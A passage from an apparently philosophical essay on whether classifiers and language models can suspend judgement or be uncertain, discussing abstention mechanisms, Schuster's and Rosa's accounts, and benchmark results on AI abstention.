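Schuster argues that merged systems come closer to suspension. A person who suspends judgement about a dog's breed is responding to the same question as a person who believes the dog is a husky. In an attached system, the classifier has already answered that question, and the check answers a different one, whether that answer is certain enough. In a merged system, "abstain" competes with "husky" as a response to the photograph.

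A learned "abstain" may be just one more class. Schuster largely accepts this for systems trained on pictures labelled "abstain". For those pictures "abstain" is the right answer, and the network learns it the same way it learns "husky". Schuster compares this to a person who concludes that a question has no determinate answer, and notes that some philosophers would not call that suspending judgement.

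The worry is weaker when only the penalties change. The network still computes a raw score for "abstain" as it does for each breed, but "abstain" is not the right answer for any training picture. Abstaining always carries a penalty of 0.2, so it is never the best possible output, but it is safer than naming a breed when the risk of a mistake is above 0.2.

However, the same penalties make the contrast with attached systems harder to maintain. As Schuster mentions in a footnote, they lead to Chow's rule, so a perfectly trained merged network would abstain on the same photographs as an attached system with correct probabilities and a threshold of 0.8. Real systems abstain on different photographs because training is imperfect, but ideal ones would differ only in their internal processing.

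The order of a program's steps seems a weak basis for deciding whether it has suspended judgement. "Husky" is only the label of the largest number on the classifier's list. An engineer could rewrite the program to check whether any number reaches 0.8 before it picks a label, and if none did, there would be no answer to block. People can also lean towards an answer and still withhold judgement, as a detective with a favourite suspect might. Flamini (2024) argues that something we call suspension of judgement is a mental act compatible with already believing an answer. If so, computing an answer first would not rule out suspension.

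Schuster's argument about explanations is stronger. Engineers can explain an attached system's abstention only by saying that its score was too low, but they can trace a merged system's abstention to parts of the picture. Schuster describes an experiment in which Thulasidasan and colleagues smudged 10% of the training pictures and gave them random labels. No picture had the label "abstain", but the network learned to abstain on smudged pictures, and a heat map of the parts that most affected its output highlighted the smudge. When they instead randomised the labels of all the monkey pictures, the heat map highlighted the monkeys' typical features.

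But an attached system's score also depends on the picture, so engineers can ask which parts of the picture lowered it. Schuster allows that they can piece together an indirect explanation, such as that the head looks like a husky's and the tail like a retriever's. That may help a user more than a heat map would. The heat map shows that the smudge triggered the abstention, but it doesn't show that smudged pictures were a problem because somebody had scrambled their labels.

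Attached systems are also easier to adjust. If a clinic decides that mistakes are worse than it had thought, it can raise the threshold in seconds, whereas a merged system was trained with the old penalty.

### Rosa on what makes a number uncertainty

In *Can machines be uncertain?*, Rosa (2026) sets aside whether machines are conscious and asks what role a state must play in a system to count as uncertainty. Rosa distinguishes uncertainty in the information a system has from uncertainty in the system's own stance. (Rosa calls the first kind "epistemic", but machine-learning researchers use that word differently.) In people, either kind can occur without the other. Someone may be completely sure that intelligent aliens exist although the evidence leaves it open, or doubt their ability to learn Italian despite conclusive evidence that they can.

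A neural network can also settle a question that its information leaves open. Suppose that the people who label product reviews disagree about whether "Thanks a lot" is sincere or sarcastic. A network trained on their labels may still classify such a review as sincere.

Storing a number with a claim is not enough to make a system uncertain about it. Suppose a medical program stores the claim that a patient has a certain disease, together with the number 0.9. When asked whether the patient is free of the disease, the program should return 0.1. If it returned 1, it would not be using the 0.9 as a degree of uncertainty. If the program also stores 0.8 for an unrelated claim, it should return 0.72 when asked whether both claims are true.

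The number should also affect what the system does. In one of Rosa's examples, a network gives a claim a probability of 0.85, and the system containing it treats every claim above 0.8 as true. Rosa prefers to say that this system isn't uncertain, rather than that it is uncertain but ignores its uncertainty, mainly because the first description is simpler. The second needs a rule for when a system inherits the uncertainty of its parts. For instance, if a system contains two networks and always follows whichever is certain, the other network's uncertainty does not seem to belong to the system.

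Rosa's example is effectively the threshold rule. With a threshold of 0.80, the dog website might give a photograph a score of 0.90. If it then prints "husky" and discards the score, on Rosa's account it has no uncertainty about the breed. If it uses the score to decide whether to ask for a second photograph, it may have some.

Rosa admits that this has a drawback, because nobody can then criticise the website for ignoring its own uncertainty. Critics can still say that it settled a question without enough information to do so, which covers most of the complaint. But the description omits whether the website computed a useful score, and that affects how to repair it. A website that computes 0.90 and discards it needs a small change to its program, while one that never computed a useful score may need retraining.

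### Maria and the largest planet

Rosa also argues that some uncertainty does not consist of probabilities. Maria, a young student, has learned that the solar system has eight planets but not what any of them are. Her teacher asks which planet is the largest. Maria understands the question and knows that the answer will have the form "x is the largest planet in the solar system". She has never heard of Jupiter or Mercury, so she can't assign a probability to either, but she is still uncertain which planet is the largest.

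A defender of probability can point out that Maria could give probabilities to a list of answers. She knows that there are eight planets, so she could call them "the one nearest the sun", "the next one" and so on, and give each a probability of 1/8. But she was uncertain before she thought of numbering the planets, and she would have been uncertain even if she had never done so.

Raleigh's account seems to fit Maria better, since she presumably believes she can't yet tell. Rosa replies that small children and animals can be uncertain without having beliefs about what they know.

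A program can represent Maria's situation without probabilities. Rosa describes one that receives a question, such as whether a patient has a certain disease, and searches its stored facts for a proof of either answer. If it finds none, it adds the question itself to its model of the world. An ordinary classifier has no equivalent step, because it starts with a list of answers and gives each a number.

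### Neural networks and language models

Rosa concludes that neural networks can be uncertain in two ways, one of which depends on how the whole network behaves. Suppose a network sorts animals into mammals and non-mammals, and for some bears it gives neither answer. It is then uncertain whether all bears are mammals, although no single number inside it represents that uncertainty. This is possible only if the network can output a value that means neither, such as 0.5, rather than only 0 or 1. The network must also have been built to handle the question, so one that classifies animals is not uncertain about where you live.

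The other way is through an output for a particular case, such as 0.2 for "bear". Rosa argues that, because the network itself does nothing further with such a number, the number becomes uncertainty only inside a larger system that responds to it suitably, for example by hesitating over a decision that depends on the answer.

Rosa says much less about language models, classing them as hybrids of neural networks and symbolic rules. Rosa concludes that hybrids can be uncertain in all these ways, but leaves a fuller analysis for later work. Unlike the bear classifier, a language model generates text one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. This difference seems important because if the model writes "I'm about 60% sure", those words can affect what it does afterwards.

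Researchers can test whether they do so in the right way by checking whether a model that writes 60% for a claim gives about 40% to the opposite claim, and whether it looks things up more often after writing 60% than after writing 95%. The reasoning models whose stated confidence tracked their willingness to commit to an answer more than the answer's correctness might do fairly well on this test. Rosa's requirement concerns the role a number plays in the system, and a badly calibrated number can still play that role.

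### Whether behaviour is enough

A hospital manager could reply that if a system abstains in the right cases and is right in the others, the hospital doesn't need to know whether the system has suspended judgement. Researchers already evaluate systems this way. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) tested AI systems on cases about unemployment insurance in Colorado, some of which lacked facts needed for a decision. GPT 5.2 was right in 85% of the complete cases but abstained in only 30% of the inconclusive ones. For Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 84% and 8%. The paper's own framework, SPEC, scored 89% on both. Someone who wrongly loses their benefits has much more reason to care about these percentages than about whether SPEC has an attitude towards a question.

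Rosa partly agrees, writing that people who want AI systems to be more uncertain want them "to behave like an uncertain agent". *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further, arguing that language models imitate judgements by a process that is not judgement. If that is right, they have no judgement to suspend. But the paper's practical advice is to preserve institutions in which people can demand reasons and someone is accountable for errors. A benefits office could follow that advice whatever its staff thought about machine minds.

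So the reply is right for most purposes, provided that "behaviour" covers more than one response to one question. *TRAPSBench* (2026) tests models with physics questions about videos and uses another model to judge whether each response is an abstention. "I'm not entirely sure, but it appears to go left" counts as an answer, while "neither" counts as an abstention if the question offered two options. But a model that answers "neither" may have concluded that the ball went straight up, which is a definite opinion. That response alone doesn't show whether it has, but a follow-up question usually would.

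The philosophical accounts suggest what else to test. If Friedman is right that suspending judgement keeps a question open, an abstaining system should be able to return to that question. Suppose a program abstains on a patient's scan on Monday and a blood test arrives on Thursday. A program that only applies a threshold does nothing with the result unless somebody submits the scan again. One that kept a list of open questions could reconsider the scan at once. A benchmark that includes each question only once would give both programs the same score.

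Rosa's requirement matters most when a system builds on its own answers. Suppose an assistant plans a journey that depends on ten independent facts, and it accurately assigns each a 0.85 probability of being true. If it accepts answers that score at least 0.8 and then discards the scores, it treats all ten as settled and presents the plan without a warning. The chance that all ten are true is 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.20. An assistant that kept the scores could calculate this and check the plan's weakest points before anyone bought a ticket. Testing the answers separately would not reveal the problem, because 85% of them would be right, matching their scores.
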